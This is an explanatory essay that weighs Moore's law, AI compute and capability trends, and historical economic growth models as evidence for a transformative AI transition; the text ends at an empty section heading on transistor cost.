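# Moore's Law and Machine-Learning Progress as Evidence for a Historic Transition

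## The argument from computing trends to a historic transition

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches a chip uses to calculate) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, described the pattern in 1965. Some technology writers start from it to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon change human life as much as farming or industry did, and perhaps much faster. They reason that computing has improved exponentially for decades and that AI depends on computing.

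The argument has four steps. Denser transistors make computing cheaper. Cheaper computing and more money allow larger training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Larger runs and better methods make models more capable. More capable models then change the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Each step needs its own evidence, because an economist could not use even a perfect record of transistor counts to work out how hospitals or building firms will use AI.

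### From transistors to AI performance

*What is Moore's Law?* (Our World in Data, 2023) explains that the number of transistors in a computer matters because computing has become faster and cheaper as that number has grown.

Cheap computing matters to AI because training a model takes a vast amount of computation. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOPS is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation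 a second, the same work would take roughly two billion years.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and using better chips. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computing explains only part of the growth.

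Better methods add to the gains from hardware. Researchers track these improvements with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare models from different years. If a new method reaches an old benchmark score with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind multiply three yearly growth factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms improve about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call the combined quantity effective compute, which is roughly the computation a developer would need to match today's results with the old methods. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, compared with about 58 from the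 hardware factor of 1.5 alone.

It is harder to say how effective compute translates into ability, and Genewein and colleagues do not claim to settle the question. Exponential growth in effective compute would make ability grow exponentially too if the two rise in proportion, but would yield only steady progress if each further step in ability takes several times the effective compute of the step before. They allow for either case, or anything in between. They also do not rule out the view that even human-level AI would be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

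The inference from a technology trend to a transformed society predates all of these figures. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In the 1980s the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a technological "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs would become unrecognisable. He was more certain that this would happen than how, which he called "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil then extended the pattern of Moore's law to technology as a whole, and in 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote of "Moore's Law for everything". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful, pointing out that the trends have to continue and that superintelligence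 has to be feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

Fisher and Severini conclude that people who disagree about transformation mostly disagree about how history works, and that anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has a great deal to prove. These conclusions fit the last step of the argument well but the earlier steps less well, because researchers now regularly measure training runs and model performance, and a forecast about either can turn out to be clearly wrong.

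### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each equal period of time. Transistor counts have grown this way. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives the average microprocessor 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is 24.6 doublings in 50 years, or an average doubling time of 2.03 years.

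On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat for decades and then rises steeply, so the most recent years look dramatic wherever the chart ends. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the axis represent equal multiples (10, 100, 1,000), so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a bend in the line means the growth rate has changed. Moore drew his 1965 graph this way, with only a handful of points.

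Some sources give doubling times and others give yearly multiples. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/T</sup> in a year. Transistor counts double about every 24 months, so they grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year.

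The steepest trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, so the time horizon grows by a factor of about 6.9 a year (2^(365/131)).

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Factors of ten per year | Five years at that rate |
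|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Our World in Data) | 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 5.7× |
| AI chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 1.49× | 0.17 | 7.3× |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 3.3× | 0.52 | 380× |
| Training compute, frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 3,100× |
| Time horizon since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 6.9× | 0.84 | 15,600× |

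The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast, but it shows how small differences in the doubling time compound into large ones. For the longer period since 2019, METR reports a doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. Growth is 3.6-fold a year with the exact figure and 3.3-fold with the rounded one, so after ten years the totals differ almost threefold.

The rows also list very different quantities. The number of transistors is a definite physical quantity. Doubling the time horizon means that a model can succeed at tasks that take people twice as long, but those tasks need not be worth twice as much.

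### What "transformative" means

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI that would set off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He thought this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

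- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- It takes the form of a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

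Karnofsky expected AI that met the detailed definition to meet the short one too, though neither strictly implies the other. The detailed definition mostly lists abilities, which people can test before the transition, but the short one describes an effect, which nobody can confirm until the transition is under way.

Neither version requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. AI that only sped up science would qualify if the speedup were large enough. Some later authors define transformative AI more narrowly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, uses the term for machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, and quotes Karnofsky's sentence as if it described the same thing.

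Many readers made the opposite mistake and took the definition to mean a smaller change, the "4th industrial revolution" they had heard AI would bring. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser replied with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the later waves of industrial technology. Muehlhauser added that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments in AI would more or less lock in a change of this size within a few decades, though it did not necessarily expect the change to be complete by then. Similarly, the effects of the industrial revolution may have been inevitable by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead.

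Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, still found the word "transformative" too vague and split it into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. *Narrowly transformative* AI would bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. *Transformative* AI would bring it to most important parts of life, as electricity did. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, which starts with much room for improvement and ends up widely used, with many applications and spillover effects. *Radically transformative* AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

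The terms are easy to confuse, because "transformative" AI as Karnofsky defines it for Open Philanthropy corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative" AI. AI with the impact of electricity would be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but not by Karnofsky's. Showing that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology therefore falls well short of what the argument from computing trends requires.

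"Comparable" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the final size of the change, its speed or its breadth. Nuclear weapons had an extreme effect on a narrow part of life. Electricity reached almost every part of life but, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's judgment, did not change the trend in measures of well-being the way the industrial revolution did. A change can also be fast without being large. Smartphones spread across the world within about a decade, but few people would rank them with farming. Karnofsky's definition is about size and sets no deadline.

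The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", over a decade instead of a century. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would mean an average pace a hundred times that of the industrial revolution. A reader could accept either the size or the pace without accepting the other.

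### Three claims of rising strength

People who cite the trends may be claiming that AI is improving fast, that it will soon do most cognitive work, or that society will change at historic speed. The trends bear directly only on the first claim. If successive models score higher on the same tests, they have improved at whatever the tests measure. AI has also produced striking results outside the tests. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and that translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks.

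The conclusion that AI will soon do most cognitive work requires the trend to continue and the tests to resemble jobs. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people used for comparison are closer to new hires than to experienced employees. Most jobs also involve other people, and a program cannot score the work automatically.

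METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. On an exponential trend, that range may not mean a long delay for the slower fields. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of ten takes about 14 months, so a field a thousand times behind software would trail it by about three and a half years if its own trend were as steep. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, so differences between fields are on their own a weak reason to expect a long delay. The messiness of real jobs is a better reason, because well-specified tests leave it out.

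In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He based this mainly on long discussions with AI researchers about the remaining technical problems, not on trend lines. He wrote that there was "little to go on" for extrapolation, and the most relevant work he could find tried to estimate when affordable computers would match a brain's processing power. Researchers now have far better data on training runs and performance, but not on the social effects of AI.

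The smooth trends that impress believers in a historic transition can also count as evidence against one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a forecastability test. As long as simple scaling models keep predicting performance, AI is following the normal course of a technology, while abrupt failures of prediction would suggest a rupture. However, the test too readily assumes that predictable progress has mild effects. A technology can improve at a steady exponential rate and still reach a point where its effects change in kind.

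Evidence that society will change at historic speed has to come from the economy, and so far there is little of it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* calls the economic effects of AI disappointing outside narrow applications such as coding and telemarketing. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes a more general objection. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and if AI were about to revolutionise everything, growth should already be speeding up. He finds this objection reasonable, especially against forecasts that transformative AI will arrive very soon. His main reply is that two centuries is too short a record, because growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history.

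## How fast the agricultural and industrial transitions were

Judging Karnofsky's reply requires a growth record much longer than two centuries, and nearly all of that record predates economic statistics. Economists reconstruct it by estimating gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. For the distant past, they estimate the population and assume that most people lived near subsistence. This assumption is roughly right until about 1800, because better farming mostly increased the population and barely raised incomes. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, starts in 10,000 BC with four million people each producing $400 a year (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in all. By 2019 the total was about $74 trillion. World output therefore doubled between 15 and 16 times in 12,000 years, and the most recent doubling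 took 19 years.

Economists disagree about how this acceleration happened. Some see a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, while others see a single process that speeds up as the economy gets larger.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used 54 estimates of world product going back two million years. Most came from a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had derived output from population. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

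He then fitted a curve made of several exponentials, which he calls growth modes. He combined an old economy of size x with a new one of size y using the formula (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>. If a is 1, the formula adds the two sizes. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and an a close to zero spreads it over a long time. The best fit has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Growth of world product under this mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
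|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold | about 160-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold | about 240-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 590-fold by 2000 | about 150-fold |

Hanson calculates the speed-up for hunting by comparing its growth rate with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He treats brain growth as the mode that came before human economies, though he admits that brain size does not translate directly into output.

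The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which means the industrial transition was much more gradual. Hanson argues that farming displaced hunting sharply because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories supplied farmers with better tools.

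If the next transition brought a speed-up like one of these three, the world economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, it would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponentials, which gave a wider range of doubling times, from about 0.05 to 4 years. He estimated the date of the next transition from how much the economy grew under earlier modes. One way of counting gave 1976, 1996 and 2072, and another gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects a change within a century or so, taking less than five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

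These forecasts depend on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of 11.6% a year. The world economy has never come close to that rate. Hanson's explanation is that the industrial transition was still only half complete. His own check gives some reason for doubt. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold. The refitted doubling time was almost unchanged at 6.4 years, but the date when industry would come to dominate moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

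Using the observed 19 years instead of 6.3 changes the forecast less than one might expect. The speed-up from farming to industry falls to about 48-fold, and the next doubling time becomes four weeks to five months. A worse problem is that two economic transitions and one comparison with animal brains are too few cases to learn much from about the range of possible speed-ups, or about whether another transition will happen at all.

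Hanson suggests that faster growth modes might appear late because a mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can begin. Many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down once its size limits them. Very rarely, one reorganises the economy so thoroughly that overall growth rises to match its own.

### Growth that rises with size

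Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the classic economic explanation for continuous acceleration. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Before modern times, better technology allowed more people to live on the same land, and those people produced more ideas. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself.

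Kremer's figures for the last few centuries before 1960 fit his model fairly well, with the population growth rate rising roughly in proportion to population. Between 1500 and 1960, world population rose about sevenfold, from 425 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25% to 2%. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. The growth rate of world population fell after the 1960s, which Kremer explains with an extended version of the model in which people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

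The general form of the idea is a short equation, in which y is the size of the economy or population and s and B are constants:

growth rate of y = s × y<sup>B</sup>

If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's basic model. If B is greater than zero, y reaches infinity in a finite time, which is y<sub>0</sub><sup>−B</sup>/(sB) years from a starting size of y<sub>0</sub>. This is called hyperbolic growth.

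Suppose B is 1 and an economy of size 1 is growing at 1% a year. Its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and it reaches size 2 after 50 years. By then it is growing at 2%, so the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5. After t years its size is 100/(100 − t), which is 10 after 90 years and 100 after 99. The doubling times 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … add up to 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. An economy that grew at a steady 1% would be only 2.7 times its original size after 100 years.

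With a smaller B, the doubling times shrink more slowly, but their sum is still finite. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

Roodman's main addition was random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward, so each run of the model produces a different history. In one simulation growth exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had not by AD 5000. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not certain. Starting from actual output in 2019, however, the fitted model gives odds of about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> that output never reaches infinity. The median date for reaching it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

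Roodman does not take the infinity literally. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. Roodman thinks such a result means that the equation stops being accurate beyond some point because it leaves out something that becomes important, such as the time new techniques take to spread or the fact that natural resources can run out. When he added resource depletion to a simulated economy, the economy grew rapidly and then collapsed.

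Roodman does defend the mechanism behind the curve. Imagine an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, output doubles. If technology also doubles, output reaches four. With four times as much to reinvest, each input can grow from two units to six in the next generation. Tripling all the inputs, including technology, multiplies output by nine, to 36. Standard growth models avoid this spiral by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman argues that these models yield steady growth because economists have built it into them. The opposing evidence is that output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with little sign of acceleration.

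Roodman also tested the fit by predicting each data point from the ones before it, and found other weak spots. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated paths, so nineteenth-century growth was a sharper break than the model predicts. Since 1990 output has been consistently lower than predicted. The model's median prediction for 2020 was growth of about 7%, roughly twice the average rate of the previous two decades. The curve describes the 12,000 years well overall, but it fits worst in the last two centuries, which have the most reliable data.

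### The dispute over the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. The ancient figures are mostly guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Having several datasets does not help much. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces their origins. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose output estimates are a standard source, relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population atlas for everything before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas, so agreement between the series may only reflect their shared source. Hanson's oldest data points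 draw on genetic evidence, which has a different problem. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay explains that it measures "effective" population size, which can fall steeply while the number of living people rises, for instance when one group replaces another.

Garfinkel also ran the test himself, using population data up to 1700, and estimated the exponent that Roodman calls B at roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with plain exponential growth throughout the farming era. He thinks a one-off change of phase explains the industrial revolution at least as well as a long acceleration does. He asks why, if scale was what mattered, the revolution began in Britain rather than China, which was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people. Farming societies also got almost all their energy from plants, through food, fodder and firewood, which limited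 how much each person could produce. Fossil fuels lifted that limit. Institutions can also matter far more than size in modern times. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, largely accepted the complaint about the data. In his reply, he calculated how much the case for accelerating growth depends on the population estimate for year 0. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the preceding 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same method gives about 100-fold growth over those 10,000 years. That is close enough to the usual estimates that the case for acceleration mostly disappears.

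Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration because a model with three separate exponentials fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly, even though its extra adjustable parameters should help it fit better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize distorts the data from that period.

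Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. Any value above zero makes growth explode eventually, and most of the range from −0.2 to 0.5 is above zero. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. His result therefore neither proves the ancient acceleration nor rules it out.

Growth could still accelerate again even if its past path was not a hyperbola. Roodman noted that Hanson, who modeled growth as a series of separate modes, had predicted an even faster future. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that growth has clearly been far faster since the industrial revolution than before it, and that if a new mode caused this, another could follow. Garfinkel himself thought that two past jumps would, on a simple outside view, suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced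 AI drive explosive economic growth?* draws a weaker conclusion, that anyone who distrusts all the models should still give explosive growth some probability because growth has sped up before. These arguments provide very little evidence about when another acceleration would happen. Christiano summarizes the results of historical extrapolation as "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

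### Slow growth during the industrial revolution

The industrial revolution looks less abrupt in the British records, which are much better than the ancient ones. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Stephen Broadberry (2022) starts with the Domesday survey of 1086 and makes annual estimates from about 1270, using manorial accounts, farm inventories, export records and other documents. Output per person grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700. Between 1700 and 1870, which includes the industrial revolution, it grew by 0.48% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 145 years.

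The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered earlier estimates of growth during Britain's Industrial Revolution, partly by correcting the weight given to the fastest-growing industries. An earlier index had filled in missing industries with the average growth of those that had data, which in effect raised the weights of cotton and iron from 6% each to 12% each. Harley's figures implied that income per person grew by 0.33% a year from 1770 to 1815, and by 0.86% a year from 1815 to 1841.

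Total output grew faster than output per person because population was rising quickly. On Harley's figures, national income rose by 1.31% a year in the earlier period and 2.23% in the later one. Hanson and Roodman model total output, so their results should be compared with these figures. Industrial Britain's combination of rising population and rising income per person was also new. After the Black Death, English output per person had risen slightly faster than it did in the first half of the nineteenth century, but it rose because so many people had died and the survivors had more land each. Broadberry also finds that industrial Britain had fewer and milder years of decline than other countries, and he thinks this contributed more to its long-run lead than fast growth in good years.

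Individual technologies improved much faster than the economy grew. The textile historian Harold Catling estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to about 2,000 hours around 1780. Power-assisted mules needed about 300 hours in 1795, and Richard Roberts's automatic mule needed about 135 in 1825. Between 1780 and 1795, the required labour halved every five or six years.

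Steam engines improved more slowly. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, early eighteenth-century engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and the best engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned about 2 pounds. For lighting, the economist William Nordhaus calculated that an ordinary worker had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours in 1800 and under half a second in 1992. That amount of light is a little less than an old 100-watt bulb gives in an hour. Most of the fall in working time came after 1850, with gas, kerosene and then electricity.

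| Quantity | Period | Change | Average time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton | 1780–1825 | 2,000 to 135 hours | 12 years |
| Coal per horsepower-hour | early 1700s to mid-1800s | 45 to 2 pounds | about 30 years |
| Labour to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light | 1800–1992 | 5.4 to 0.00012 hours | 12 years |
| Transistors per chip (Our World in Data) | 1971–2021 | 2,308 to 58.2 billion | 2 years |
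| British output per person (Broadberry) | 1700–1870 | about 2.3-fold | 145 years |

Moore's law is much steeper than any of the older trends. Transistor counts doubled more often in 50 years than world output did in the 12,000 years up to 2019. Yet even the older technologies improved several times as fast as British output per person. This is mainly because, as the economic historian Anton Howes points out in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, an improvement raises total output only in proportion to the size of the sector it affects. An industry that makes up 6% of production and grows by 10% a year adds just 0.6 percentage points to overall growth. An invention also stops adding to growth once it is in use everywhere it is useful. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal and later ones gain less, until every farm has a tractor.

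Measurement problems may explain part of the gap. Price indices often miss new products and improvements in quality, which is why Nordhaus studied light. Official statistics can record the prices of candles and lamps accurately and still miss most of the fall in the price of the light they produce. Better statistics would narrow the gap, but light is a small part of what people consume, and correcting its price could not make measured output for the whole economy double every 12 years.

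Rapid progress in one technology is therefore weak evidence, but still some evidence, of rapid growth in the economy. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Two centuries later, the economy was also doubling about every 15 years. Someone in 1750 who noticed how fast science was growing would have had a rough idea of how fast the economy could eventually grow, but not of when. Hanson cautiously suggests that computer hardware might be a similar sign today. But many other things also grew fast in the eighteenth century and then slowed, and nobody at the time could reliably tell which one indicated how fast the economy would grow.

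### Why today's growth rate cannot last

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that growth of a few percent a year is highly unusual, though people who doubt that growth will accelerate often treat it as the normal state of the economy. Growth since 1950 looks steady on a chart that begins that year, but it appears as a nearly vertical line at the end of a chart that begins in 5000 BC.

He then asks how long such growth could continue. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Farming began more than 8,200 years ago, so growth at the present rate cannot last as long as farming already has. A related calculation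 gives an earlier limit for energy use, which would match the combined output of all the galaxy's stars within about 2,500 years if it grew by 2.3% a year.

Critics reply that economic value can grow without using more atoms. A better song or medicine may use no more matter than a worse one, and there are vastly more ways to arrange atoms than there are atoms. Karnofsky accepts that he has not proved endless 2% growth impossible, but he asks what reason there is to expect it, given how strange a world it would need.

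Karnofsky sees three main alternatives, which are that growth could fade, explode, or be ended by a catastrophe. An explosion would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20. But at the present growth rate, the limit is so distant that it gives no reason to expect an explosion this century, or even this millennium. Karnofsky's arithmetic would still hold if growth stayed near 2% for another thousand years and then faded.

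## Transistor density and the price of computing

The evidence on computer chips is far better than any estimate of ancient output, because manufacturers have published transistor counts since the 1970s. "Moore's law" covers several quantities that people often treat as one: how many transistors fit on a chip, how fast they switch, how much energy they use and what each one costs. Until the mid-2000s these all improved together. They no longer do, so transistor counts are a much less reliable guide to the price of computing than they used to be.

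### Moore's two predictions

Moore's original claim was about manufacturing cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Every chip needs silicon and a package, however few components it holds, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. But a single faulty component can ruin the whole chip, and each added component makes a fault more likely.

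In a simple model, the cost per usable component is lowest at a particular chip size. Suppose every chip costs the same to make and each component has a 98% chance of working. A chip with N components then works with probability 0.98<sup>N</sup>, and the cost per usable component is proportional to 1/(N × 0.98<sup>N</sup>). This cost is lowest at about 50 components. It is about twice as high with 10 components, and about five times as high with 200 because fewer than 2% of those chips work. If engineers halve the failure rate to 1%, the cheapest size doubles to about 100 components.

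Moore estimated in 1965 that chips with fifty components had the lowest cost per component. In his *1995 SPIE Speech*, he put the figure for 1962 at about ten. He judged in 1965 that this number was doubling roughly every year and saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in five years.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) analyzed the causes of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The most complex chips had gone from one component in 1959 to roughly 65,000, close to a doubling every year. Chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface.

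Moore thought engineers had little left to gain from clever design. His 1975 example, a memory chip, already had so little wasted space that he allowed at most another factor of four from this source. Chips would keep getting larger and their lines finer, and those two changes alone had been doubling the number of components per chip every 1.7 years. He therefore expected growth to slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. People now call this version Moore's law. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was talking about computer performance.

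### Why smaller transistors were also faster

Adding transistors does not automatically make a computer faster. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the full rule, now called Dennard scaling.

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on a control terminal, the gate, turns on a current through a channel. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. The gate stores electric charge, so the circuit uses energy each time it charges and discharges the gate. That energy is roughly CV<sup>2</sup>, where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Multiplying by f, the number of these cycles per second, gives the power, CV<sup>2</sup>f.

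Now shrink every dimension by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator.

1. The transistor's area falls by k<sup>2</sup>, so k<sup>2</sup> times as many fit in the same space.
2. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by k<sup>2</sup> and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
3. The designer lowers the voltage by k as well, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor at its old strength.
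4. The gate now holds k<sup>2</sup> times less charge, while the current that moves it is only k times weaker. Switching therefore takes k times less time, and the chip can run k times faster.
5. Power per transistor, CV<sup>2</sup>f, changes by (1/k) × (1/k<sup>2</sup>) × k, which is 1/k<sup>2</sup>.

When transistors' dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of k, k<sup>2</sup> times as many fit in the same area and each uses 1/k<sup>2</sup> as much power, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre. With k at about 1.4, a typical step from one manufacturing generation to the next, customers got twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast on the same power.

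| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Voltage stuck, speed still rising | Voltage and speed both stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm<sup>2</sup> | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Speed | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.7× |
| Heat per mm<sup>2</sup> | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

Dennard's rule failed in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. This leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt that designers take off the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. Leakage was negligible while thresholds were high, but by 2005 it was a large part of a chip's power use. The insulator had also shrunk to about 1.2 nanometres (billionths of a metre), or roughly five layers of atoms, and electrons were passing through it. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1 and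 have come down only slightly since.

With the voltage stuck, raising the speed further would have doubled the heat per square millimetre at each generation, as the middle column of the table shows, so manufacturers stopped raising it. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740,000 cycles a second. Its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, about 5,000 times as fast. The fastest desktop chips twenty years later ran at about 6 billion.

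Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. This speeds up a program only if its work can be split into pieces that run at the same time. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, even unlimited processors cannot make the program more than ten times faster. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits up very well, so the end of Dennard scaling hurt AI much less than it hurt ordinary software.

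### The cost of a transistor

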